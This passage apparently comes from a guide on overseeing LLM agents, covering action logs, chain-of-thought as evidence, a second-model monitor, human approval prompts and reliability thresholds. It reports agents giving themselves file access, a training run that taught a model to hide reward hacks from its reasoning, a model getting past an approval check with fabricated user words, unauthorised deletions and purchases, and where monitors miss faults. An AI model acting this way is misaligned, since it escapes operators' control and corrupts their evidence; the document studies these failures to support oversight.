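A correct end state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Kaynar and colleagues made some files unreadable and normally stopped agents from changing the files' permissions. When they lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could give itself access. The researchers count this as a recovery, but an operator who had locked the file on purpose would call it a breach. The operator would need the log to see that the agent had changed the permissions. Rabanser and colleagues examined full records of the customer-service runs for a similar reason, since the final outcome doesn't show whether the agent verified the customer's identity.

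### Written thoughts as evidence

In the original ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues presented thoughts as a way for people to understand the "decision basis" of an agent's actions. Readers could tell which facts came from a tool and which from the model's memory, and could correct an agent during a run by editing its thoughts. Such edits can change an agent's actions, which shows that thoughts influence actions, but an action can also have causes that the model never wrote down.

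Rauba and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues as evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't faithfully explain its answers. They add that future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, leaving less text to read. Operators of hosted models often can't read the full thoughts even now, because providers return a summary or nothing.

An accident at Google gave a measure of how training can make thoughts less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. A shortcut here is a reward hack, a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. These figures come from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's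 Shortform*:

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in the thoughts | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty seems to have taught the model to write less about shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's thoughts, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the case to show why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

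This was one small run that didn't produce any released model, so the percentages don't carry over to other agents. They still illustrate how to read thoughts. Suppose that an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of runs and never mentions one it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, the chance that a run with clean thoughts contains one is

(0.10 × 0.112) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.112) ≈ 1.2%

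At 36.4%, clean thoughts would still lower the chance from the original 10% to 3.9%, but they would be about three times less reassuring than before. An admission in the thoughts is much stronger evidence, and operators should follow it up.

Cheng also reports that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control its written reasoning. A model with this ability could leave a reason out of its thoughts, but a high score doesn't mean that it does.

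### A second model as monitor

Few operators have time to read every log, so some might give the job to another model. Kaynar and colleagues tested this in the experiment where one tool failed during each task. Without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in a wrong or unsupported answer varied from about 6% to 26% between models:

| Agent's model | Wrong or unsupported answer | Right answer | Admitted failure or no result |
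|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but gave a wrong or unsupported answer more than three times as often. The type of fault still explained more of the variation in these answers than the choice of model did.

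The first version of the monitor simply asked a language model whether the agent had made up its answer. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answer, so Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checking to ordinary code. In the final design, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each step once an error has appeared and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor goes through up to four checks:

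1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under the first check, since a correct total may not appear in any single output.
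4. Sonnet checks the remaining answers for drift, meaning that the agent has answered a different question.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken objection doesn't have to ruin a correct result.

| Outcome over 2,100 runs | No monitor | Monitor without the drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
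| Admitted failure or no result | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full monitor reduced wrong or unsupported answers for all four models. The two Llama models gained most, with right answers rising from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Haiku's right answers fell by 5.7 points, partly offsetting a 6.9-point drop in its wrong ones. The recalculation step caused some of the lost right answers because it mishandled tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total.

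The monitor helped least with the most harmful fault, a tool returning partial data. It cut wrong or unsupported answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check the rate was 40.7%. The monitor starts work only after an error appears, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The final checks don't help much either, because if the agent correctly adds up half of a sales table, the total matches the rows it received. A check against something outside the run, such as the number of rows the table should have, could reveal the missing rows.

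These results may overstate how well the monitor would work for an operator. Its instructions describe several of the faults in the test and how to recover from each, while an operator's tools may fail in ways that nobody has listed. The monitor also runs on Sonnet, a stronger model than any of the agents use, and makes an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test whether using Sonnet as the agent would have worked better at the same cost.

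They also found that the choice of what to grade affects how far graders agree. Two models, Haiku and Sonnet, graded the same 216 runs in two ways. First they sorted the runs by behaviour, using categories such as retry loop, drift and fabrication. Then they compared each final answer with the known correct one and chose among the three outcomes in the tables above. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

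κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

| What the models graded | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 67% | 0.58 |
| Answer against the correct one | 94% | 0.91 |

Graders probably disagree more about behaviours because a run can fit several at once, such as a retry loop that ends in drift, and they have to decide which one mattered. Comparing $32,000 with $48,750 requires much less interpretation. Having fewer categories also makes chance agreement more likely, but kappa corrects for that. Two models can agree because they share an error, so agreement doesn't prove they are right. But if they disagree a third of the time, the measure can't reliably track whether an agent is improving.

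Operators rarely know the correct answer to a live request, but they can collect past requests with known answers and test the agent on them, using copies of the records. They can repeat the test whenever the model or a tool changes.

### Human approval before a call

Logs and end-state checks find an error after it happens, but an approval step can prevent one because the harness can hold a call until a person approves it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems with such a step and found that most require approval for single commands or calls. Claude Code, for example, requires it before every shell command, and ChatGPT Actions before every call to an outside service.

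Single calls can be hard to judge. For the water bottle, an approver might see this:

`return_delivered_order_items("#W7310", ["6534"], "credit_card_1187")`

or this:

"Return one water bottle and refund $46.25 to the card ending in 1187. This uses the only return request for this order."

The second version describes the effect and includes the rule that matters to the shopper. The harness should build this version from the call's inputs and the shop's records. If the agent writes it, the approver is relying on the agent's summary, the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. The harness also has to record the approval itself, because Claude Fable 5.1 once got past an approval check by quoting words the user had never written.

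*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever code is in that script. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often approval works.

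People who answer approval prompts may not be reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It suggests having prompts show whether an action can be undone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed read its approval requests less closely. This could be a sensible way to divide attention, but it won't help if an approved action takes effect before they can interrupt.

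The rule for when a question is worth asking can be adapted to approval. If p is the chance that a call is wrong, L the resulting loss, c the cost of a review and d the chance that the reviewer notices the error, a review is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of refunds are wrong, each wrong refund costs $100, and a review costs $0.50. An attentive reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves $0.90 per refund on average. A tired one who catches 40% saves $0.40, less than the review costs. Adding prompts for harmless calls can tire reviewers and lower d, the share of errors they catch, on the important calls. Darapaneni and colleagues note that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action for agents in production, so operators have to estimate it from their own records.

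Asking only about calls with serious consequences can save the reviewer's attention. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, lets its agents read logs and documentation freely and edit files in the user's project folders. The agents need confirmation to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the home directory, where a changed settings file could alter the agent's own permissions. The user can also choose a stricter mode in which the agent only proposes changes.

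Operators can also let users write standing permission rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review, using a simulated agent that goes beyond the user's request. It measures completion of the required actions as well as blocked overreach, because a rule that blocks everything would also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

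A reviewer can also approve a series of calls that are acceptable one by one but not together. For example, an agent could split a large refund into several that each fall below the shop's limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this problem with 80 volunteers, who made 960 approval decisions using one of four screens:

| Screen | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
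| Conventional | A bare request for approval |
| Action-grounded | The call's inputs as well |
| Chronological log | The inputs, the policy and earlier actions in order of time |
| Cumulative consequences | The same facts, with linked actions and their combined effect |

The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing them shows how much organising the evidence helps. The study also includes legitimate requests, because without them a screen that made people refuse everything would seem to work.

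*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to reach the same goal when a user refuses a call, so a user who denies access to a password file may have blocked only one way of getting the password. The harness needs a way to record that the user has ruled out the goal as well as the call.

### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent's required reliability rise with its autonomy. A developer can reject a change that a coding assistant suggests, but no one is there to reject the actions of an unattended customer-service agent. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may therefore be acceptable in the first role but not in the second.

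The required success rate depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the operator can tolerate an error rate e after review, the agent must succeed at least this often:

a = 1 − e / (1 − d)

For a shop that can tolerate errors in 2% of requests:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 30% | 97.1% |
| 0% (no review) | 98% |

A reviewer who catches only 30% of errors lowers the requirement by less than a point. An operator who relies on review should therefore measure how many errors the reviewer catches, for example by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many are caught.

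The formula treats all errors alike, but a deleted database is worse than a late refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. An instruction in the prompt is not enough for calls like these, and the harness should block them until someone approves them.

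They also suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from testing to live use. An operator can set these thresholds separately for each type of call. The shop might let its agent look up orders alone from the first day, but require a person to approve refunds until the agent's record on them is good enough.
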